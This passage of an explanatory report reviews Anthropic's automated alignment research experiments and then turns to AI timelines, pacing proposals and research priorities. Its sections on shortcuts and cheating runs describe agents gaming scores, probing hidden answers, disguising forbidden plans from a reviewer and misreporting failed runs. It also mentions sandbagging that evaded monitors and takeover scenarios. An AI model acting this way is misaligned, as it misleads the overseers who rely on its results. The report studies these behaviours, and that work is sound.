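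Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five more days. They worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. In the made-up example above, the researchers would have raised the strong model from 60 to 64.6 per cent, and the agents to 79.4 per cent.

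The agents did best when the researchers gave them only a little direction. Each started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as to look inside the model or to change how much weight each example got. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. When they could choose their own steps, they tested doubtful ideas with a quick, small experiment before committing to a full one.

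Most of the methods were simple enough for people to follow. One estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, based partly on whether the untrained student agreed with it, and corrected the doubtful ones. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have inventing them. That supports Leike's earlier argument that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it, at least when the idea has a score.

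The human score of 0.23 is a weak baseline, though, because the two researchers were tuning existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and try many more. The agents made rapid progress on the problem, but the experiment doesn't show how far good human researchers would have got with 800 hours and the same freedom.

### The shortcuts the agents found

The researchers also built tests in mathematics and computer code, where the models had to judge whether a solution was correct. They kept these two for checking whether methods carried over, because agents working on them directly found ways to score well without learning anything from the teacher:

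- On the mathematics problems, the most common answer was usually right, so an agent had the strong model choose that.
- On the code, agents wrote tests, ran the programs and read off which ones worked.
- Agents also worked out which language model had written each program, and which models' programs were more often correct.
- Some trained the same model many times with different random starting values, kept the luckiest result, and built on it.
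- An agent could change its answer to one test question, see whether the score rose, and so learn the hidden answer.

Running a program to see whether it works, though normally sensible, defeated the purpose here, because the problem was meant to represent a future in which people have no such check. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries, but none of them had predicted the tricks, despite working hard to remove patterns that agents could exploit. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Some of the tricks also worked on the harder questions that the researchers had set aside to test for them.

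The agents could see a score after every attempt, so they could choose methods that happened to suit the test set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The 0.97 result is therefore probably somewhat too high.

### How far the methods carried over

Trying the methods on new problems is a better test. The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods for chat to mathematics and code, changing only their settings. The top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still about twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse than its teacher on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

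Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training infrastructure. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* made this failure its headline. Anthropic calls the method the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tried on a production model.

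Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out Sonnet's opinions well enough for the method to use them. They had asked it only for a one-letter answer, without letting it reason first. They may be right. One failed attempt with one method is weak evidence that nothing would have worked, but it is good evidence that a method can do very well on small models and still need substantial human work before it is useful on a large one.

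### Ten alignment failures

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), set agents to work on ten undesirable behaviours that people already know how to measure. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a better way to train a small, freely available model. Anthropic already had some experience with such work. In March it had described A3, an agent that reduced safety failures in language models with little human help.

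Each attempt went through the same steps:

1. The agent read a survey of earlier research, looked at what the other agents had tried, and chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before it had any results, so that it couldn't change its explanation afterwards.
3. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected it if it used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
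4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for all five agents to see.

For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests) at once. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalizes a method that does poorly on any one benchmark. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 63 per cent, but the geometric mean is only 43 per cent. A method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks at all gets an overall score of zero.

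The original version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best result for each failure.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
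| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acts harmfully or covertly to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
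| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The figures don't show that sycophancy is harder to fix than deception, because the researchers used different benchmarks for each failure and often different models. They also picked models with much room to improve. But the agents made progress on all ten failures, and for each one the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers then chose a leading method for each failure and tried it on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, where it still helped. It also reduced almost every kind of bad behaviour in conversations run by Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations that might lead another to misbehave.

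This is better evidence than the April study's because the researchers had learned from the earlier cheating and hid more of the test material. They also found that agents who worked on only one benchmark didn't produce methods that carried over, so the variety of the tests improved the quality of the research.

### What the gains cost

The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, measured by tests of knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. This check caught only large losses. A model could lose roughly 11 to 13 points on the instruction-following test before the check rejected the method. All ten reported methods lowered that score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The method for reward hacking, which has the most impressive figure in the table, also lowered the model's mathematics score by 10 points.

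None of these losses was statistically significant alone, but a fall in all ten cases is unlikely to be chance. Chen and colleagues included these figures in a revised version of the paper. They also changed their claim that the methods preserve general capability to say that they "largely" preserve it, and dropped "Reliably" from the title. A company would want to know whether a model had become more honest or just worse at doing what people asked, and a few short tests can't fully settle that.

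### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

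The humans got one attempt and no results to learn from, whereas the agents made about 150 attempts on a typical failure and saw a score each time. Taking the best of 150 slightly noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't regard this as a direct comparison. Every human idea for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, but some of those zeros may be misleading. An idea could score zero by failing to improve just one benchmark, and its inventor might have fixed that after seeing the result.

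Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, on average, while six human researchers closed 20 per cent, but the two averages are not directly comparable. The agents' figure is an average of the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure is an average of all the ideas, good and bad. When Anthropic compared the best agent method with the best human one, the agents' method did only 20 per cent better. The two methods were also similar, as both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would have answered without pressure.

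The agents also depended on human ideas in another way. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents improved this human-invented technique over many attempts. When the researchers started 30 new runs from the human proposals, the agents did no better than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. The agents in both sets of runs had read the same human research, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, this result doesn't mean that human ideas are useless.

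The agents can keep working for about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find.

### The runs that cheated

Claude Opus 4.8 also looked for cheating by reading the full record of each attempt, including the agent's written reasoning. It found 39 cases among 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it made training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts did more than one of these. One agent planned to describe its data so that it would look "genuinely generic". No cheating attempt became a reported result, and the only one to reach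 the top three on its leaderboard was a lucky resubmission.

The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the monitor was the same model as the agents and may have shared their blind spots, as Bowkis and colleagues would expect. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, since this model's plans to misbehave still tend to appear in its reasoning, but warns that later models may be different. Agents that try harder to hide give some reason to worry, because Anthropic found in March 2025 that models of the time could deliberately do poor research without simple AI monitors noticing.

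### A rehearsal for a handover

The last experiment in the August study comes closest to bootstrapping, because a weaker model helped align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. On a general capability index, Sonnet scored 156 and the early Opus 158. Sonnet could write training data but not change the training method, and it had to reduce all ten failures at once. The researchers rejected any solution that made Opus refuse more harmless requests or become more aware that it was being tested.

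In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual alignment training.

That comparison favors Sonnet. Sonnet was trying to raise its score on a Petri audit of ten failures, and the researchers used the same audit to compare its model with the released one. Anthropic's usual training has to prepare a model for much more than those ten failures. The early Opus had also already been trained on some alignment data, so Sonnet wasn't starting from nothing. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether further reinforcement learning on other tasks would undo the improvement.

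Still, one model made a slightly more capable model behave better, quickly and with little help, which is a step that bootstrapping needs. The experiment didn't include the riskier step of deciding whether the improved model was safe enough to take over the research, since it ended with a score and didn't require anyone to trust Opus on the basis of that score.

### The work that people still did

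In both studies, people chose the problem, built the tests and decided what would count as success, which took a lot of skilled work. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers to check that the official answers were right and that the model was misbehaving rather than misunderstanding. In April, tests that experts had built carefully still contained several shortcuts. Once agents can search for methods this cheaply, a bad test does more harm because they will quickly find its flaws.

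Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, agrees that choosing what to measure is often the hardest part of experimental alignment research. He counts this choice as conceptual work because no score shows whether someone has chosen well, and he expects it to be harder to automate than the experiments.

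Anthropic has published the code for both studies, but no outside group seems to have repeated either. The nearest independent evidence is from an October paper about agents that create benchmarks. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. This is compatible with the August finding that human starting points made no difference, because agents looking for a training method can drop ideas that score poorly, while agents designing a benchmark have no score to correct them. The paper also found that current agents aren't good enough at pinpointing reward hacks, so for now people can't safely leave it to agents to find the flaws in a test.

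Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", the ability to sense which ideas are promising. That seems right for problems like these two, where an experiment takes minutes or hours. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days. If each of 150 methods needed a three-day trial, five agents working in parallel would take 90 days, most of the five-month pause available to a company with a six-month lead. Chen and colleagues worry that such slow feedback will make alignment fall behind capabilities, on which companies can get feedback more easily. They propose training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, so that agents can run fewer of them.

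The August study also didn't test whether agents could choose the right question, because people had already identified and measured every failure in it. The failures that matter most in a more capable model may be new, or so rare that nobody has built a benchmark for them. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system on the history of earlier models to predict the next generation's failures. This might work for failures that develop gradually, but past models would offer little guidance about a kind of failure that none of them had shown.

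The agents in both studies also didn't have to decide what a puzzling result meant. When the label-correcting method failed on Sonnet 4, the cause could have been that the researchers had asked Sonnet for its opinions badly, or that the method only suited small models. An overall safety assessment consists largely of such judgements, and an agent's skill at raising a score is weak evidence of how well it would make them.

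Judging a superhuman system would be harder still. The researchers could calculate a PGR only because they had the correct answers and had hidden them from the agents. Nobody will have an answer key for a superintelligence's most advanced work. Anthropic hopes to find a weak-to-strong method that works on many problems with known answers, then use it to train agents for work that is harder to grade, such as planning a research project. People would have to trust that the method still worked on those tasks. The agents' best method scored half as much on code as on mathematics, and the researchers could see the drop only because they already knew which programs were correct.

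## Whether the capabilities would arrive in the order the plans need

Claude agents can already find ways to reduce bad behaviour that people know how to measure. Before AI becomes too capable to control, people also need AI that can judge results nobody can score, and enough time to use it. Each of the main plans depends on an order of this kind:

- **Bootstrapping:** trustworthy AI that does useful alignment research, then time to use it, then superintelligence.
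- **Plan A:** a deal with working inspections, then expert-level AI, then years of alignment research, then superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030.
- **Plan C:** safeguards that hold up to Min-H, then Min-H itself, then a completed handoff before competitors catch up.
- **Theory first:** a sound theory of goals and agents, then an AI built on it, before anyone builds a superintelligence without it.
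- **Formal guarantees:** usable world models and specifications, then gatekeepers everywhere, then AI dangerous enough to need them.
- **Halt and enhancement:** an enforceable halt, then enhanced humans, then a solution to alignment, before the halt breaks down.
- **Working forward:** visible signs of each new danger, then a safeguard, then the danger itself.

The plans need the capabilities to arrive far enough apart, as well as in the right order. An automated alignment researcher that appeared a week before superintelligence would be almost useless, because its research would take time.

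### Estimating the chance that the order holds

Bootstrapping is the easiest plan to quantify. Let *A* be the date AI starts doing useful alignment research, *S* the date somebody builds superintelligence, and *D* the number of years the research takes. The research finishes in time if *A* + *D* comes before *S*.

Nobody knows *A* or *S*, but a planner can give each an expected date (μ) and a standard deviation (σ), which measures how far the real date might fall from the expected one. The two dates probably also have a positive correlation (ρ), because cheaper chips or a better training method would bring both forward. If they follow a joint normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then

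P(*A* + *D* < *S*) = Φ( (μ<sub>S</sub> − μ<sub>A</sub> − *D*) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>S</sub>² − 2ρσ<sub>A</sub>σ<sub>S</sub>) ),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

Suppose a planner expects superintelligence 1.5 years after useful automated research, with a standard deviation of two years for each date and a correlation of 0.6 between them. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. The denominator is √(4 + 4 − 4.8), or about 1.79. If the research takes a year, the numerator is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the chance of finishing in time is Φ(0.5 / 1.79), or about 0.61. The table gives this chance for other values.

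| Correlation | No time needed | One year needed | Two years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 57% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 61% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 71% | 29% |

If the two arrival dates have a correlation of 0.6, superintelligence comes before any AI that does useful alignment research one time in five. In those cases the plan fails even if the research takes no time. A higher correlation makes the gap between the dates more predictable. This makes the plan more likely to succeed if the expected gap is longer than the research takes, and less likely if it is shorter, because the plan then works only if the gap is unusually long.

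If both dates came a year earlier, all these figures would stay the same. But there would be less time to develop Wentworth's theory or MIRI's enhanced humans, because that slow work has to begin long before *A*.

If AI progress as a whole went twice as fast, the expected gap would shrink to nine months and both standard deviations to one year. The chance of finishing a year's research in time would fall from 61 to 39 per cent. If the research also went twice as fast, the chance would stay at 61 per cent. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.6, safety research would go about 1.5 times as fast, and the chance would be about 54 per cent.

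The formula covers only timing. People could finish the research early and get it wrong, or fail to notice that *A* had arrived. *D* may also be the hardest number to estimate, because nobody has aligned a superintelligence.

### Forecasts that date several steps

Using the formula seriously would require forecasts of *A* and *S* that were made together. Many well-known forecasts date only one milestone. For instance, a table in *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists forecasts from the site Metaculus of a 25 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. Such dates don't help much with the order, since an AI that counts as general might have been doing alignment research for years or might have only just started.

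The AI Futures Project dates a sequence of milestones:

- **Automated coder:** a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
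- **Superintelligence.**

The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) shows how it calculates the first date. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers at leading companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. He assumed that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would move the date up to about November 2027. The group's full model has many more parts but is similarly sensitive to poorly measured numbers.

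The group has also estimated something close to the gap between *A* and *S*. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Kokotajlo expected about one year between full coding automation and superintelligence, and his colleague Eli Lifland expected about two. In the example above, a one-year gap would give a 50 per cent chance of finishing a year's research in time, and a two-year gap would give 71 per cent. But this assumes that an AI that can fully automate coding is also a good alignment researcher. If AI can write all of a company's software before it can judge a safety assessment, the useful gap is shorter. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of *A* itself.

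These forecasts also change quickly. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that advised on *AI 2027*, found that the scenario's authors drifted towards later dates during 2025 and that two of them shifted back towards earlier dates in early 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

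A larger change came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had previously given only a 50 per cent chance that such a researcher would arrive before 2029.

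METR's estimate is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR put the speed-up at 1.9 times, but other assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of those tests also had clear goals and checkable results, so the speed-up may not extend to the judgement that alignment research needs.

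Faster automation doesn't have to shorten the gap. Tom Davidson points out in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI could automate AI research soon without superintelligence following quickly. He separates three links in the feedback loop:

1. Better AI provides more research labour.
2. More labour produces more research, unless researchers run short of computing power for experiments.
3. More research produces better AI.

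METR's findings made Davidson much more confident in the first link. They ruled out the strongest claims about computing shortages, but he thinks a shortage could still slow research later. If it did, people would have more time to use automated researchers before superintelligence arrived, provided the alignment research needed less computing power than other research.

Others expect much less time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. The round-up also covers many sceptics. If Christiano is right, a plan that needs a year of automated research after *A* has almost no chance without a pause.

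### How one predicted order has turned out

*AI 2027* predicted its steps in enough detail to be checked. Its authors have graded it twice, in early 2026 and in August.

| Step in *AI 2027* | Predicted for | The authors' later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents do everyday tasks, unreliably | Mid-2025 | Correct, and few people used them |
| Specialized agents start to transform coding | Mid-2025 | Fairly accurate |
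| AI is great at helping with AI research | Late 2025 | It helped a lot with coding, but less with the rest |
| AI automates much of coding | Early 2026 | Very accurate |
| China merges its AI projects and gives priority to computing power | Mid-2026 | Apparently not |
| The leading company can resist criminal hackers and disgruntled insiders | Mid-2026 | Probably not, though it may protect its models better than its other systems |
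| Full coding automation leads to superintelligence | 2027 | Not yet due |

The capabilities have come in roughly the predicted order, though usually later than predicted. Overall progress was about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted, according to the first grading, and 70 to 90 per cent as fast, according to the second. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR was right, AI was speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

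The steps that depended on governments and security have done worse, and several plans need steps of that kind to come first. *AI 2027* also put its leading company three to nine months ahead of most competitors, while the AI Futures Project estimated the real lead among American companies at zero to two months. Plan C assumes a lead of one to twelve months.

This is one scenario, graded by its own authors, and its most important step hasn't happened yet. Larger records of AI forecasts don't settle the question either. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It grades each event separately, so predicting two events a year too early would count as two misses even if they happened in the right order. Nobody seems to have counted how often published sequences of AI milestones held. A confident estimate that a plan's steps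 will come in the required order therefore depends on a model or somebody's judgement, with no track record to test it against.

### Why checkable abilities have come first

Reinforcement learning requires some way to score a model's results. A proof checker can score millions of attempted proofs quickly and almost without error, but nobody can score choices of research direction that way, because a choice may take years to prove right or wrong. AI should therefore improve faster at writing proofs than at choosing research directions, and so far it has.

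Mathematics is the clearest example. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, and a computer checked the proof. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

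Software shows a similar trend. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, a 27-hour horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, to nearly seven working weeks.

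The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons themselves could be 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

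Ordinary work inside AI companies looks harder still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at an 80 per cent success rate. Estimates based on METR's tests were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's own data and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's. If the 33-fold difference stayed the same, performance on real work would be only about 18 months behind performance on the tests, the time needed for five doublings at 3.6 months each. But Naam finds that the difference is growing.

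METR has also tested judgement directly, by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The failure to design useful evaluations is especially worrying for bootstrapping, because Anthropic's experiments suggest that designing them is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research.

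Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on its own staff's tasks and grades them by the standard it expects of employees. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans, which would be dangerous in an AI that had to assess its own safety research.

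An earlier test shows how such a mistake happens. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In a safety test, the same mistake could make a dangerous model look incapable.

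### Whether judgement will follow quickly

AI might catch up at these tasks soon. In the scores Epoch AI reported in October and November, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 65 per cent and its successor 82. That suggests fast progress, though the scores are comparable only if Epoch marked both models the same way. Epoch has already removed one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch has also partly automated that work. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks as AI reaches the standard for each.

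AI also shows early signs of progress in research judgement. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, described in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste. P-Zero used tasks with checkable answers, so the results show that AI can learn this kind of judgement on such tasks, but not that the judgement carries over to safety assessments, which nobody can check.

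Companies also have a strong incentive to improve judgement, because they need it for their own AI research. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thinks it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" will be the bottleneck for the automated coder. An agent that misreads its results or cheats on its tests is less useful, however well it writes code. If Halstead is right, companies' own incentives would partly produce the required order, because they couldn't fully automate AI research until their models were more honest and careful. But they might still be able to automate it with models that were honest about code, where lies are fairly easy to catch, and unreliable about everything else.

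By definition, good judgement must arrive no later than superintelligence. But AI could become dangerous earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as worrying that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Such a swarm would have to be very good at hacking, which gives quick feedback, but not at philosophy. For the plans that rely on automated research, the deadline for good judgement may therefore be when AI can defeat its developers' safeguards, which could come well before *S*.

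People also have to be able to tell that an AI's judgement is good before they can rely on it. This may get harder, because as models improve, the reasoning they write down is becoming a less reliable guide to their behaviour.

The evidence suggests that judgement will arrive later than skill at checkable tasks, but it doesn't show how much later. A delay of a few months would matter little under Plan A, but under Plan C it could use up a company's entire lead.

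### Whether developers can change the order

Developers partly control these dates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Amodei proposed a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers.

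Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The waiting periods would have a larger effect if developers kept to them as AI research accelerated.

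| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the invented example, a year's research has a 61 per cent chance of finishing in time. Postponing superintelligence by three days would raise that chance by less than a fifth of a percentage point. The longer waiting period delays the later milestone by 1.5 to 3 months more than the earlier one. If it widened the gap between *A* and *S* by the same amount, the chance would rise to between 64 and 66 per cent. Postponing superintelligence by two years without postponing *A* would raise the chance to 92 per cent.

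A delay that moves both dates equally gives human researchers more time, but it doesn't give them more time with AI help. The waiting period could provide that, because Amodei's wording would bar developers from using a new model to make future models more capable, but not from using it for alignment research. Developers could then use each new model for safety research for two or three months before using it to work on its successor. But a regulator would have to tell the two kinds of research apart, which is difficult because, as Leike noted in 2022, the daily work is so similar.

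Lifland supports the waiting period but disagrees with Amodei about how much time people need. He reads Amodei as thinking a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Much of this disagreement is about *D*. A national slowdown might be long enough if the remaining research takes months, but a decade of research would require something like *Plan A* or MIRI's halt.

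A company that slows down alone may also achieve very little. In a statement Downes quotes, Anthropic said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is". Its six-week delay is useful practice in slowing down, but if competitors overtake Anthropic, the date of superintelligence may hardly change.

On 30 November, The Next Web reported, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only when developers have shown that their safeguards are adequate. Safeguards would then have to come before more capable models, which is the order the plans need. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses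 much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

Even with a better measure, somebody would have to decide whether the safeguards were adequate, and existing methods for deciding this are poor. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which could slow progress without anyone first having to prove that a model was safe.

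## Which research priorities follow for today

Nobody knows how much time will pass between the first AI that can do useful alignment research and the first superintelligence. People can still work out what they would need when an automated researcher arrives, and prepare it now. Much of this preparation is learning how to judge AI, because people can't make much use of an automated researcher if they can't tell its good research from its bad.

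### Sorting the work by what it improves

Carlsmith pictures each developer as having a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build and use safely. The developer has to keep its frontier inside its range. He names three "security factors" that decide whether it can:

- **Safety progress** extends the range. Better control over an AI's motives does this, and so do tighter limits on what a misbehaving AI could reach.
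- **Risk evaluation** shows where the range ends and how close the frontier is. It includes tests for dangerous abilities and motives, forecasts and safety cases.
- **Capability restraint** keeps the developer from crossing the edge. It may come from the developer's own caution, a shortage of chips, a law or a treaty.

Carlsmith describes three things that help an AI developer avoid harm. Safety progress removes dangers, risk evaluation detects them, and restraint allows the developer to wait until it is safe to continue. Developers' ability to evaluate risk is currently weak.

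He doesn't rank measuring AI safety, making AI safer, and halting development, but his comparison with explorers suggests a reason to start with measurement. Without it, a company can't tell whether a new training method has made its AI safer. Governments will also find it hard to agree to halt development if they can't see the danger, and if they do halt it, they need to know when they can let it resume.

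### Tests that somebody can mark

The alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) finds research problems by working backward from safety cases. It sketches the safety case that a promising agenda would eventually have to support, then looks for holes in the argument. The team expects it can restate many of these holes as well-defined problems in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science, so that specialists could solve them without first forming a view about superintelligence.

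Some of the largest holes concern tests. Researchers need substitute problems that have known answers but are hard for the person or AI under test to judge. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources:

- **Tasks that only an expert can mark.** Researchers can give a non-expert some form of AI assistance and use the expert's marks to measure how much it helped.
- **Research that ended after a model's training data did.** Researchers can give the model the notes, meeting records and code from partway through a project, and compare how it continues with what the original team did.

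UK AISI also wants realistic stand-ins for future alignment problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse. If scores on a problem rise with every new model, companies will probably solve it without special effort. It asks for a benchmark of how well AI judges research advice, along with evidence that scores on it don't just follow general progress in AI. Checking whether scores rise with general progress is a good way to find work that won't happen by default, though next year's models may still solve a problem that today's can't.

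Human supervision can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) distinguishes *R*, the reward that people actually give an AI's answer, from *R*\*, the reward they would give if they made no mistakes. An AI that can predict the difference could learn to exploit people's mistakes. Anthropic suggests experiments in which researchers know *R*\* from the start, so they can check whether a method for repairing a faulty *R* brings it closer to *R*\*.

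Redwood Research would ideally like experiments that train AIs on easy tasks and test them on harder ones to produce a graph. The graph would show how well aligned an AI is on tasks of a given length and difficulty, depending on the length of its training tasks and the quality of the supervision. Developers could then extend the curve to tasks that nobody can check. Greenblatt doesn't expect the measurements to be that neat, but developers could use even a rough graph to see if alignment fell quickly as tasks became harder.

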